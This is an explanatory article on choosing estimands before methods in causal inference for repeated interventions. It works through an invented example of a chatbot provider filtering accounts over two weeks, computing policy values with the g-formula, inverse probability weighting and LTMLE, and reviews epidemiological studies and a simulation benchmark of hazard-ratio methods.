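# Choosing the Counterfactual Before the Method When Evaluating Repeated Interventions on Deployed AI Systems

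## What has to be specified when a system is changed more than once

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with what would happen, or would have happened, if people did one thing and not another. Epidemiologists developed much of it to study treatments that doctors start, stop and adjust over months or years. Companies that run AI systems now face similar questions. A company tightens a content filter, adds human review, suspends some accounts and later restores a few of them, usually making each change in response to how things went after the previous one. To judge whether these changes worked, the company has to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different course of action. There is fairly little choice of alternative when the company makes a single change, but a lot when it makes several, and the answer depends on which alternative it chooses.

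Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to learn its estimand. Many in the field think researchers should choose the estimand before the statistical method. Quintana's lecture slides, *Asking –and answering– causal questions using longitudinal data*, borrow a slogan from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "Define first, identify second, and estimate last". The statistician Didelez, in the handbook chapter *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, concedes that researchers still debate whether an ill-defined question can lead to valid causal conclusions. But she gives a strong reason to start with the question. Bias is a systematic gap between the estimand and the average result of an analysis, so an analyst who has not named an estimand has trouble saying whether the analysis is biased.

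### Two weeks of filtering

Suppose a chatbot provider can put an account under strict filtering in week 1 and again in week 2. Between the two decisions, an automated monitor gives each account a risk signal, high or low. In week 3, the provider counts the accounts with at least one misuse incident. The numbers that follow are invented and small enough to check by hand.

In week 1 a coin flip decides which accounts get strict filtering. Filtering changes how people use the chatbot, and the signal is high for 60% of the accounts without it and 20% of the accounts with it. In week 2 the provider's staff decide, mostly following the signal, and filter 80% of the high-signal accounts and 20% of the low-signal ones. A high-signal account then has a 0.40 risk of an incident in week 3 without week-2 filtering and a 0.20 risk with it. For a low-signal account the risks are 0.10 and 0.05. Week-1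 filtering has no further influence on the risk once the signal and the week-2 decision are known.

With 2,000 accounts and no sampling noise, the provider's records look like this:

| Week 1 | Signal | Week 2 | Accounts | Accounts with an incident in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | High | Unfiltered | 120 | 48 |
| Unfiltered | High | Filtered | 480 | 96 |
| Unfiltered | Low | Unfiltered | 320 | 32 |
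| Unfiltered | Low | Filtered | 80 | 4 |
| Filtered | High | Unfiltered | 40 | 16 |
| Filtered | High | Filtered | 160 | 32 |
| Filtered | Low | Unfiltered | 640 | 64 |
| Filtered | Low | Filtered | 160 | 8 |

Of the 1,000 accounts without week-1 filtering, 180 had an incident, compared with 120 of the 1,000 accounts with it. One could defensibly report that filtering cut incidents by six percentage points. A manager deciding whether to filter every account all the time needs a different number, which can be calculated from the same records.

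### Potential outcomes and policies

A potential outcome is the outcome that would occur under a given intervention policy, whether or not anyone followed it. Let Y be 1 for an account with an incident in week 3 and 0 for one without. A1 and A2 are filtering in weeks 1 and 2 (1 for filtered, 0 for unfiltered), and L is the signal. Y(a1, a2) is the outcome an account would have if the provider set its filtering to a1 in week 1 and a2 in week 2. Every account has four potential outcomes, from Y(0, 0) to Y(1, 1), and the provider observes only one. Didelez points out that no study design can reveal the effect on a single individual without extra, untestable assumptions. Estimands are therefore usually averages over a group.

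Leaving out the second argument is a choice, and it is easy to make without noticing. If the provider sets only week-1 filtering, the outcome is Y(a1, A2), where A2 is whatever the staff would have chosen for week 2. The comparison of 120 incidents with 180 is of this kind, because it concerns week-1 filtering followed by the staff's usual decisions.

An intervention policy is a rule that says what the provider does at every decision time. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins call this a treatment strategy, plan, protocol or regime. A static policy fixes every action in advance, for example "filter in both weeks". A dynamic policy lets the action depend on what the provider has observed so far, for example "filter in week 2 only if the signal is high". Hernán and Robins give the example of withholding antiretroviral drugs from a patient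 with HIV until their count of CD4 immune cells is low, then treating them continuously. A stochastic policy draws the action at random with stated probabilities, which may depend on the history. The staff's habit in week 2 amounts to a stochastic policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

Some policies, called modified treatment policies, start from what people would have done anyway and shift it. *Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies* (McGrath, Kawahara and colleagues, 2025) compares two antidepressants under such a rule. Patients may take breaks from the drug as they and their doctors see fit, but once they have gone a set number of months without it, the strategy requires them to take it, unless they have become pregnant or had weight-loss surgery. This is closer to how people take medicine than a rule that everyone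 takes every pill, and it is probably also closer to how a company runs a filter.

The policy value is the expected outcome if everyone followed the policy from start to end. In the example, it is the share of accounts with an incident in week 3, so lower is better. An effect is the difference between two policy values, and there are many possible pairs. A yes-or-no decision every week for a year allows 2 to the power of 52 static policies, about 4.5 quadrillion. Even the two-week example has eight deterministic rules if the week-2 action can depend on the signal, which makes 28 possible comparisons, not counting stochastic policies. Hernán and Robins conclude that the average causal effect of a treatment that varies over time is "not uniquely defined" until someone specifies the strategies.

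### The assumptions

The next step after defining the estimand is identification, which means showing that the estimand can be computed from observable data under stated assumptions. An estimator is the calculation used to approximate the estimand from the actual data. The standard approach to identification for a sequence of interventions requires four assumptions.

Consistency links the records to the potential outcomes. If an account had filtering a1 in week 1 and a2 in week 2, its observed outcome must equal Y(a1, a2). This fails when one label covers different actions. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (Oganisian and Roy, 2020) gives the example of low blood pressure, which people can reach through exercise and diet or through medication, and these probably affect the heart differently. "Strict filtering" has the same problem if the provider changed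 the filter's threshold halfway through the study and logged both versions under that name.

Sequential exchangeability means that, given the recorded past, who receives the intervention next is unrelated to what their outcomes would be under each policy. In week 1 the coin flip guarantees this. In week 2 it holds if the staff saw only the signal and otherwise chose arbitrarily. It fails if they also read conversations, filtered the accounts that looked worst and kept no record of what they had read. In the sequentially randomized experiment that Hernán and Robins describe, investigators assign treatment at random at every decision time, with probabilities that depend only on recorded history. This design guarantees sequential exchangeability, but they note that researchers seldom use it. Without such a design, no test on the data can show that the assumption holds.

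Positivity means that every action the policy calls for had some chance of occurring in the data, for every relevant history. Whether it holds depends on the policy being evaluated. In McGrath and colleagues' version, only actions that can occur under that policy need to occur in the records. If the staff had filtered every high-signal account, the records would not show what happens to those accounts under "never filter", but they could still be used to evaluate "filter when the signal is high".

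The last assumption, no interference, is that filtering one account does not change another account's outcome. Oganisian and Roy illustrate a violation with two patients in one hospital room, where giving one antiviral drugs lowers the other's risk of infection. The assumption also fails when a person who encounters a filter on one account continues from a second account.

Didelez notes that only positivity, of these four, can be checked empirically, and only for a given set of recorded variables. Judging the other three depends on knowing how the data came about. A company has an advantage over most epidemiologists here because it wrote the rules its systems follow, at least where software rather than a reviewer made the decision.

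### The g-formula, by hand

James Robins proposed the formula that turns these assumptions into a number in 1986. For two decision times, with week 1 randomized, it reads:

P(Y(a1, a2) = 1) = Σ over l of P(Y = 1 | A1 = a1, L = l, A2 = a2) × P(L = l | A1 = a1)

Each assumption justifies one step of the derivation. Because A1 was assigned by coin flip, the accounts with A1 = a1 have the same distribution of Y(a1, a2) as all accounts, so we can consider them alone. Their overall risk is the average of the risks at each level of the signal L, weighted by P(L = l | A1 = a1). Sequential exchangeability then lets us consider only the accounts with A2 = a2 within each signal level. By consistency, the potential outcome for those accounts is the recorded outcome, and positivity ensures that such accounts exist. If week-1 filtering had depended on characteristics of the accounts, the formula would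 also have to average over those characteristics.

For "never filter", the signal weights come from the accounts without week-1 filtering. Sixty per cent of these have a high signal and a risk of 0.40 when unfiltered. The other 40% have a risk of 0.10 when unfiltered, so the policy value is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. For "always filter", the signal weights have to come from the accounts with week-1 filtering, and the policy value is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.

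Looking only at the 440 accounts that actually had no filtering in either week gives too low a figure. Eighty of them, or 18%, had an incident, well below 28%, because the staff mostly left low-risk accounts unfiltered. Adding the signal to an ordinary regression does not fix this, because week-1 filtering works partly by changing the signal. *Chapter 24 Time-varying confounding*, a teaching text from Oxford's statistics department, uses the same two-treatment case to show that neither including nor omitting the intermediate variable gives a correct estimate.

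The formula extends to other policies. For a dynamic policy, the rule determines the week-2 action at each signal level. Filtering in week 2 only when the signal is high, with no week-1 filtering, gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. For a stochastic policy, one first averages the risk over the possible actions at each signal level. Under the staff's usual practice, the risk is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24 for a high-signal account and 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09 for a low-signal account. The policy value without week-1 filtering is therefore 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.18, which matches the 180 incidents among 1,000 accounts.

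Real data have more decision times and many more variables, so nobody can fill in a cell for every possible history. Oganisian and Roy describe the usual workaround, g-computation. The analyst fits one model for how the intermediate state responds to past treatment and another for the outcome. The analyst then simulates each person's states one period at a time under the policy and averages the predicted outcomes. If the policy is dynamic, the simulation applies the decision rule after each new state.

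Inverse probability weighting is another estimator for the same estimand. It gives extra weight to each account that followed the policy, to make up for similar accounts that did not. Among accounts without week-1 filtering, only one in five high-signal accounts went unfiltered, so each of the 48 incidents in those unfiltered accounts counts five times. The 32 incidents in unfiltered low-signal accounts count 1.25 times each. The total is 240 + 40 = 280 per 1,000, the same 0.28 as before. With real data and imperfect models, the two calculations can disagree even though they estimate the same quantity. *On estimands in target trial emulation* (2026) bases its method for studying time-varying treatments on this separation of estimand from estimator. It chooses the estimand first so that the effect keeps a clear meaning even if the statistical model is wrong.

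### One dataset, many correct answers

Applying the formula to each policy gives the following shares of accounts with an incident in week 3:

| Week-2 rule | No filtering in week 1 | Filtering in week 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter no account | 0.28 (never filter) | 0.16 (week 1 only) | −0.12 |
| Filter every account | 0.14 (week 2 only) | 0.08 (always filter) | −0.06 |
| Filter only when the signal is high | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
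| Usual week-2 practice | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Every entry comes from the same 2,000 accounts under the same assumptions, and every entry is correct, but there is no single answer to how much filtering reduced misuse. Always filtering reduces misuse by 20 points compared with never filtering. Adding week-1 filtering to the staff's usual practice reduces it by 6 points, and adding it to a rule that catches every high signal in week 2 reduces it by 4 points. A provider that wanted to impress could report the 20-point reduction and a critic could report the 4-point reduction, and neither would have made a statistical mistake.

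Always filtering can also be compared with what actually happened. Across both halves of the coin flip, 300 of 2,000 accounts (0.15) had an incident. Always filtering would have lowered that to 0.08. Epidemiologists call this contrast a population intervention effect, and they sometimes express it as the share of cases the intervention would prevent, here 0.07/0.15 or about 47%. Didelez cites research on children's health behaviours that used the same contrast and estimated that sustained adherence to guidelines would have lowered the 13-year risk of overweight or obesity by 5 percentage points, about 17% of that risk. Such figures depend on how much of the intervention people were already getting. If the provider had never filtered anyone, the baseline would have been 0.28, and always applying the same filter would have prevented 71% of cases.

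Providers often want to make a smaller change than any in the table. They might keep the staff's habits and add only the rule that every high-signal account is filtered. This is a modified treatment policy. Without week-1 filtering, its value is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.156, compared with 0.18 under the old habits.

### Total, joint and direct effects

Researchers have names for the main families of comparison, and the names matter because people often report one and discuss another.

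The total effect of week-1 filtering is its effect through every route, with later decisions left to follow as they would. In the example it is 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.06, which the coin flip lets us measure directly. This effect includes the staff's reaction: in week 2, they filter 56% of the accounts that were not filtered in week 1 but only 32% of those that were, because fewer of the latter have high signals. The extra filtering of accounts left unfiltered in week 1 makes up for some of the missing protection, so the total effect is half the size of the 12-point effect that appears when nobody filters in week 2.

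*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) gives the algebra for a two-period case in which each treatment is assigned at random with probability p. The effect of the first treatment on the final outcome is its direct effect plus (γ2 + α2p)ρ1. Here ρ1 is the change that the first treatment makes to the chance of the intermediate state, γ2 is the influence of that state on the outcome when there is no second treatment, and α2 is the amount by which the second treatment alters that influence. For the chatbot, the direct effect is zero, ρ1 is −0.4, γ2 is 0.30 and α2 is −0.15. If the provider replaced the staff's judgement in week 2 with random assignment, the effect of week-1 filtering would be −0.4 × (0.30 − 0.15p), which is −0.12 when p is 0, −0.09 when p is 0.5 and −0.06 when p is 1. The effect of the first treatment thus depends on the probability of the second, even when the first week is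 perfectly randomized.

A joint effect compares policies that set the action in both weeks. The obvious comparison is between always filtering and never filtering, which gives an effect of −0.20. This is smaller in magnitude than the sum of the separate effects of filtering in week 1 only (−0.12) and week 2 only (−0.14), because week-1 filtering leaves fewer high-signal accounts for week-2 filtering to help. Didelez calls this a causal interaction, meaning that the effect of intervening on one treatment depends on the value at which the other is fixed.

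"Direct effect" is the most ambiguous of the terms. Didelez uses *controlled direct effect* for the effect of the first treatment with the second held at a chosen value. In the example, this is −0.12 with week-2 filtering off for everyone and −0.06 with it on. Even with week 2 held fixed, week-1 filtering can still act through the changed behaviour that the signal picks up. If the signal is also held fixed, the effect of week-1 filtering is zero, because all of it runs through that route. One analyst can therefore report no direct effect and another a direct effect of 12 points, and both can be right. Whether to adjust for a variable that the intervention has altered depends on the target effect, a point that *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (2026) makes about studies of pairs of people followed over time. Conditioning on such a variable may be part of the definition of a controlled direct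 effect, but when the target is the total effect of a sustained policy, it can block a pathway that is part of that effect.

In the chatbot example the effects differ in size but, apart from the zero, all point the same way. In other cases they can point in opposite directions. Supplement 2 to *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Causal Estimands* (Junker, Schoedel and Pargent, 2025) simulates a trial that randomly assigns people to use a social media app from 8 to 10 pm or to stay off it. Participants then do as they like until midnight, and the outcome is sleep quality the next morning. The total effect of early use is +0.33, a slight improvement. Yet compared with no use at all, early use alone lowers sleep quality by 1.10, late use alone by 3.00, and use throughout the evening by 4.60. The total effect is positive because late use is more harmful than early use, and people who stayed off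 the app early are more likely to use it late. The settings in the published code imply that about half of them do, against roughly 2% of those who had already used it.

The simulation uses settings chosen to make the point, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are. The mechanism is fairly ordinary, though. A safeguard would look harmful in the same way if staff relaxed their other checks enough whenever it was switched on.

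Junker and colleagues also estimated each effect from a sample of 2,000 simulated participants. Their estimate of the joint effect of use throughout the evening was −4.32, reasonably close to the true value. They define the direct effect of early use by holding both later use and evening rumination at the levels they would have had without early use. Their estimate of this effect was +0.83, while the true value was −0.35. The direct effect is not identifiable because unmeasured traits influenced both rumination and sleep, but the total and joint effects still are. The choice of estimand therefore also determines which assumptions a study needs.

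A similar pattern appears in real data. Quintana analysed 7,973 schoolchildren over four yearly waves and estimated how being bullied affects anxious and withdrawn behaviour. The immediate effect was 0.23 or 0.24, depending on the model. In a cumulative model, the effect of each additional wave of bullying was 0.14, and the total effect of bullying in a distant earlier wave was 0.07. These estimates measure different effects, and a reader who saw only one of them could think the harm was large or small. Some of the spread may also come from the models' different assumptions about confounding.

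### Population, outcome and follow-up

Naming two policies is still not enough, because a policy value is an average over some group of some outcome at some time.

Even within the provider's own records, the estimated effect depends on which accounts are included. Among the 1,000 accounts without week-1 filtering, week-2 filtering lowers the risk by 0.20 for a high-signal account and by 0.05 for a low-signal one, an average of 0.14. The average is 0.18 among the 560 accounts that staff chose to filter in week 2, because most of them were high-signal, and 0.09 among the other 440. A provider considering whether to scrap week-2 filtering should use the 0.18, and one considering whether to extend it to every account should use the 0.09.

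A change in who enters the study has similar consequences. If the provider had enrolled calmer accounts, 30% of which had high signals without week-1 filtering and 10% with it, then with all else equal, the value would be 0.19 for never filtering and 0.065 for always filtering. The effect of always filtering would shrink from 20 points to 12.5, even though the filter was the same.

The outcome determines which policy looks best, and "always filter" looks best if the outcome counts only incidents. Hernán and Robins remark that the best strategy for a drug is almost always dynamic, because doctors need to stop treatment when it becomes toxic. Filtering also does harm by blocking legitimate requests, which a count of incidents leaves out. Suppose the provider filters everyone in week 1. Moving from "filter only high signals" to "filter everyone" in week 2 lowers the incident share from 0.12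 to 0.08, but it does so by filtering the 80% of accounts whose signal is low. That is 20 additional account-weeks of filtering for each account spared an incident. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm from filtering, which the provider has to include in the outcome or report next to it.

McGrath and colleagues argue that the length of follow-up is a defining feature of the effect. Their data included weight measurements for up to 24 months after patients started an antidepressant. They did the study because early weight gain leads patients to give up their medication, and for that question they consider outcomes up to about six months relevant and doubt that later ones are. A longer follow-up also makes identification harder, because sequential exchangeability and positivity then have to hold at more decision times. If the chatbot provider counts incidents only in week 3, it misses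 any that the filter prevented in weeks 1 and 2, and it can't tell whether people return to their old behaviour in week 6.

Some members of the population may have no outcome to measure. In the antidepressant study these are patients who die, since weight change has no meaning after death. One response is to estimate what would happen if the treatment strategies also included an intervention that prevented all deaths, but McGrath and colleagues think clinicians rarely want to know this. Another is to compare the survivors under each strategy, but these may be different kinds of people unless the strategy has no effect on who survives.

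Providers meet the same problem when they close accounts. An account that closes in week 2 cannot have an incident in week 3, so recording it as a success credits the filter with the effect of the closure. Dropping closed accounts can also bias the comparison if week-1 filtering influences which accounts close, because the accounts that remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

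## Starting from a familiar method

Many analysts choose a method before they choose a counterfactual. They pick a method their field already uses, run it on the data and treat whatever it estimates as the answer. An epidemiologist may fit a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. An economist may choose two-way fixed effects, a regression that gives every unit and every period its own baseline. A chatbot provider may have a dashboard that compares accounts with and without a safeguard.

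There are good reasons to start from a familiar method. If ten teams evaluate ten filters with the same method, readers can at least compare the results, which is hard when each team defines its own estimand. Many people have used the standard software, so someone has probably already found its worst bugs, and reviewers know where it tends to go wrong. A team that always runs the same analysis also has fewer chances to pick a comparison that makes its filter look good.

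The best reason to start from a familiar method is precision. An estimate can be wrong because the method targets the wrong quantity (bias) or because the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample (variance). Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. A method that uses most of the data can have so little variance that its estimate is closer to the right answer, on average, than a noisy estimate of the right quantity. How often this happens depends on how far the method's target is from the right quantity.

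### Two standard analyses of the filter

In the chatbot example, the obvious analysis compares accounts with filtering in both weeks to accounts with filtering in neither. Of the 320 accounts filtered twice, 40 had an incident (0.125), compared with 80 of the 440 accounts never filtered (0.182). The difference is about −0.06. The true difference between always and never filtering is −0.20, so the dashboard would miss more than two thirds of the effect. (The total effect of week-1 filtering also happens to be −0.06, but that is an accident of the numbers.)

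The comparison fails because the staff chose which accounts to filter in week 2. As the previous section showed, this makes the risk without filtering look too low. It also makes the risk with filtering look too high, because half of the accounts filtered twice have a high signal, compared with 20% of all accounts filtered in week 1.

A careful analyst would notice this and adjust for the signal. But week-1 filtering works only by changing the signal, so the adjusted regression estimates its effect as zero. The regression attributes an effect only to week-2 filtering, which lowers the risk by 0.11 on average across the 2,000 accounts. A manager who believed the zero estimate would drop week-1 filtering and keep week-2 filtering for everyone, and the share of accounts with an incident would rise from 0.08 to 0.14.

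Here the zero is the right answer to a narrower question, the effect of week-1 filtering with the signal held fixed. In real data, the estimate may be wrong even for that question. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, show that adjusting for a variable the treatment has changed can produce an apparent effect when the treatment affects nobody's outcome. This happens when the adjusted variable and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, which for the chatbot could be how determined a person is to misuse it. If filtering puts off casual misusers, the accounts that still have a high signal after filtering belong mostly to determined ones, while high-signal accounts without filtering belong to a mixture of the two. Comparing these two groups would make the filter look harmful.

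More data would not fix either problem. With two million accounts instead of 2,000, the dashboard would still show −0.06 and the regression estimate would still be zero, but with narrower error bars.

### The smelter workers

James Robins ran into this problem through occupational medicine. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that he helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases. Lawyers and officials wanted to know whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a worker's illness or death. He took statistics classes to answer this question, and learned that most biostatisticians thought only randomized trials could establish causation, which nobody could ethically run with harmful chemicals.

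In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), Robins described the difficulty of studying exposures that last for years. Workers who leave a job receive no further exposure. Disabled workers tend to leave, so leaving also predicts death. The workers with the largest cumulative exposure are therefore partly the ones who were healthy enough to stay, which makes the exposure look safer than it is. If past exposure also influences who leaves, a standard analysis can underestimate the harm whether or not it adjusts for employment status.

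He responded by treating the study as a double-blind randomized trial that had lost its record of each worker's assigned protocol. He showed that the g-formula from the previous section could still be used to work out how mortality depends on the protocol. In data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, this method showed higher mortality from lung cancer and from all causes, but the standard methods did not. Nobody knows the true effect in these workers, so the disagreement cannot prove which analysis was right. The case for the new method rests on its derivation and on the assumption that the records captured why workers left.

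### Methods built for repeated decisions

Analysts now have several estimators for this situation and could adopt any of them as the standard. The estimators differ in which part of the data they model.

G-computation simulates forward, so it needs models for both the changing states and the outcome. Schomaker, Luque-Fernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Using Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Complex Settings with Dynamic Interventions*, note that with three changing covariates, the analyst needs three models for each time point plus another for the outcome. An error in any of them can carry through to the result. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the null paradox, in which the fitted models lead an analyst to find an effect where none exists. Chen, Hu and Li (2024), in *A flexible Bayesian g-formula for causal survival analyses with time-dependent confounding*, link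 this paradox to models that are too simple and replace the usual regressions with flexible combinations of decision trees.

Chen and colleagues also describe a version that avoids modelling the changing states. It works backwards:

1. Fit a model for the outcome given the full history, and predict each account's risk if the last action followed the policy. For "always filter", the predictions are 0.20 for a high signal and 0.05 for a low one.
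2. Fit a model for those predictions given the history up to the previous decision. Among accounts with week-1 filtering, 20% have a high signal, so the average prediction is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.
3. Continue to the first decision and average over everybody.

This gives the same 0.08 as the forward calculation. The backward version usually gives only averages, while the forward simulation can also give other features of the outcome, such as its median.

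Inverse probability weighting models who receives treatment instead of modeling the outcome. Each account's weight is one divided by the probability that an account with its history would have received the treatment it did. Robins and colleagues describe a person with a weight of 4 as contributing four copies of themselves to an imaginary population in which the recorded covariates no longer influence treatment.

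For "always filter", the calculation uses only the 320 accounts that had filtering in both weeks. In week 1, a coin flip gave each account a 0.5 probability of being filtered. In week 2, that probability was 0.8 for accounts with a high signal and 0.2 for those with a low one.

| Signal | Probability of filtering in both weeks | Weight | Accounts | Copies | Incidents | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
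| High | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 160 | 400 | 32 | 80 |
| Low | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | | | 320 | 2,000 | 40 | 160 |

The result is 160/2,000 = 0.08. A fifth of the copies have a high signal, the share that week-1 filtering produces when nobody selects accounts afterwards. The table also shows a weakness of the method, since half of the weighted incidents come from eight accounts. Chance could easily add four more incidents among the low-signal accounts, which would raise the estimate to 0.10.

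With many decision times, an analyst has far too many policies to estimate each one separately. The analyst can instead fit a formula for the policy values, called a marginal structural model, to the weighted data. Robins and colleagues use one in which the log-odds of the outcome change by a fixed amount for each unit of cumulative dose. The formula is an assumption and may be wrong. In the chatbot example, the first filtered week lowers the risk by 12 or 14 points and the second by only 6 or 8, so a formula that subtracted the same number of points for each week would not fit.

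Robins and colleagues strongly recommend stabilized weights for repeated treatments. These weights replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of the treatment given past treatment only. In the example, 32% of accounts with week-1 filtering also had it in week 2, so the weights become 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6. The estimate is still 0.08 and is no more precise, because the value of each of the four policies is estimated separately. Stabilizing generally improves precision once a marginal structural model links the policies.

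Weighting does not work when positivity fails. It fails in occupational cohort studies because workers who are off the job cannot be exposed. Robins and colleagues therefore say that marginal structural models should not be used in these studies, even though the problem arose there. They recommend g-estimation instead, which models the effect of treatment at each time in turn.

Longitudinal targeted maximum likelihood estimation (LTMLE) models both the outcome and the treatment. It follows the backward steps above, but after each outcome regression it uses the weights to correct the predictions before moving to the earlier decision. LTMLE is doubly robust, which means that with enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome regressions or the models for treatment and dropout are right.

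A simplified version of the correction gives the right answer in the example. Suppose the analyst leaves the signal out of the outcome model, which then predicts a risk of 0.125 for every account under "always filter". In the weighted table, the 400 high-signal copies have 80 incidents where the model predicts 50, and the 1,600 low-signal copies have 80 where it predicts 200. Overall, the model predicts 90 too many incidents across 2,000 copies, or 0.045 per copy. Subtracting that from 0.125 gives 0.08. If the outcome model had been right and the weights wrong, the answer would still have been 0.08, because there would have been no prediction errors for the weights to multiply. Instead of subtracting, LTMLE fits a small extra regression at each step, which keeps the predicted risks between 0 and 1.

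Double robustness does not add information that the data lack. Schomaker and colleagues studied when children with HIV should start treatment. They followed 2,604 children for up to 30 months, and the usable sample shrank to about a tenth of its original size. Their weights are based on the product of the probabilities of treatment and of staying in the study over the whole period, so they can become unstable. Their data analysis and simulations showed that LTMLE could still give good estimates, but its performance varied considerably between policies, depending on how many children in the data had followed each one.

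All of these methods can estimate the same policy value. *Causal Inference for Longitudinal Data*, an online textbook chapter, defines the target in each case as the average outcome under a stated treatment rule. The analyst therefore has to specify the rule, which a dashboard doesn't require. This makes g-methods much safer as a default, but the provider still has to decide whether to compare always filtering with never filtering or with its staff's usual practice. Robins does not seem to favour a single standard. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, he thinks the best approach varies with the causal question and trusts a finding only when several quite different modelling strategies produce it.

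### Why hazard ratios differ without confounding

Some familiar methods have a further problem in how they express the effect. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those who have not had it yet, and a Cox model estimates the ratio of two hazards. This ratio can differ between a whole population and the groups within it even when treatment is perfectly randomized.

Suppose a provider assigns filtering by coin flip and leaves it on. Half of the accounts are risky and half are calm. Each week, an unfiltered account with no incident so far has a 40% chance of its first incident if it is risky and a 10% chance if it is calm. Filtering halves both figures. The hazard ratio is therefore 0.50 within each group in every week, but the ratio for all accounts together drifts:

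| Week | Hazard without filtering | Hazard with filtering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.119 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.58 |

Risky accounts have their first incident sooner and then drop out of the calculation, and this happens faster without filtering. By the start of week 3, risky accounts make up 31% of the unfiltered accounts that remain and 41% of the filtered ones. The filter is as effective as before, but the two groups being compared now have different proportions of risky accounts.

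The ratio within groups is a conditional hazard ratio, and the ratio for the whole population is a marginal one. Statisticians call a measure non-collapsible when the two can differ in this way. Differences in risk are collapsible. Over three weeks, filtering lowers the risk of an incident by 29.6 percentage points for risky accounts and 12.8 for calm ones, and the overall reduction of 21.2 points is their average.

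This weakens the argument that a standard method makes results comparable. Two providers with identical filters could fit the same Cox model and get different hazard ratios, because one followed accounts for longer or had a different mix of users.

### Karim's benchmark

The most direct test of choosing a method first is a simulation by the epidemiologist Ehsan Karim. In *Best for which estimand?* (2026), he compared the main methods for treatments that people start at different times, using artificial data for which he could calculate every true effect.

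Each simulated person has a hazard of 0.12 × exp(−0.70A + βAV + 0.5L). A is 1 for people on treatment and 0 otherwise, V is a fixed trait that may alter the treatment's effect, and L is a risk factor that changes over time. When V is zero, treatment roughly halves the hazard at a given level of L. At each visit, L equals 0.8 times its previous value, minus 0.5 if the person was already on treatment, plus a slight upward drift and random noise. People with a high L are more likely to start treatment, and once they start they never stop. L is therefore a time-varying confounder with the same structure as the chatbot's risk signal.

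Karim simulated 31 settings. Most combined three strengths of the trait V, three rates of starting treatment (about 9%, 20% and 35% per visit) and samples of 500 or 2,000 people. The others included stronger confounding and an additional unmeasured risk factor that did not influence treatment. He generated 1,000 datasets per setting and calculated the true effects from 20,000 simulated people.

He then scored all the methods against one "true hazard ratio", as in a naive benchmark. This was the population effect, on the log scale, of always versus never treating from the first visit.

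| Method | How it works | Effect it targets | Gap from the shared truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential stratification | Compares each person who starts treatment with people still untreated at that time | Effect among people who start | +0.33 |
| Risk-set matching | Does the same, but only with untreated people who were about as likely to start | Effect among people who start | +0.32 |
| Conditional sequential Cox | Starts a new "trial" at every visit, pools the trials and adjusts for covariates | Hazard ratio among people with the same covariates | +0.15 |
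| Standardized sequential Cox | Uses the same trials but averages over everyone eligible | Population effect, pooled over starting times | +0.20 |
| Weighted marginal structural model | Weights the whole cohort | Population effect from the first visit | +0.12 |
| Naive Cox with changing treatment | Relates the current hazard to current treatment | No causal effect | +0.76 |

A gap of 0.33 is large enough to turn a true ratio of 0.50 into about 0.70. Karim calls such gaps phantom bias because each causal method came within 0.043 of its own target on average, and the gap arises only because the benchmark scored the method against a different target. He excludes the naive model, whose gap of 0.76 also includes real confounding.

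Karim defines the target of the matching methods as whatever number they would converge to with unlimited data. As he notes, a correctly programmed method can't be biased for a target defined that way. So the benchmark shows that it is unfair to call these methods defective, but it doesn't help a doctor who wanted to compare always treating with never treating and used matching because it was the department's standard method. For that doctor, the 0.33 is an ordinary error. Non-collapsibility explains only part of it, and the rest would remain on any scale because the methods describe different people and policies.

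The best method also changed with the target. Karim counted which method came closest on average in each of the 31 settings. The conditional Cox model was closest in 22 settings when the target was the conditional hazard ratio. The marginal structural model was closest in 24 for its own population effect. A version of the sequential Cox method that ignores later switching was also closest in 24 for the effect of assignment (being assigned to start, whether or not people then stick to it). For the effect among people who start, the two matching methods together were closest most often. However, the conditional Cox model was closest in 15 settings for the population per-protocol effect, ahead of the standardized method designed for it, at 11. The true values fell into two clusters, and within a cluster the rankings were close to ties.

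Karim also checked how often each method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, which should happen in 95% of datasets. With the quick standard formula, they did so in 90% of datasets for the conditional Cox model, but in only 77% for sequential stratification and 82% for risk-set matching. The formula treats the matched groups as fixed, although a new sample would have produced different ones. A bootstrap that resampled people and matched them again raised those two figures to 96% and 95%. He ran it in only three settings with 100 datasets each, and he doesn't present it as a proven repair. These results weaken the case for choosing the method first, since off-the-shelf reliability is supposed to be one of its advantages.

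Naming the estimand did not prevent errors from bad models either. When Karim left out one measured confounder, the estimates shifted by 0.45 to 0.50 on the log scale, and the standard intervals contained the true value in less than 20% of datasets. This shift was larger than any of the phantom biases.

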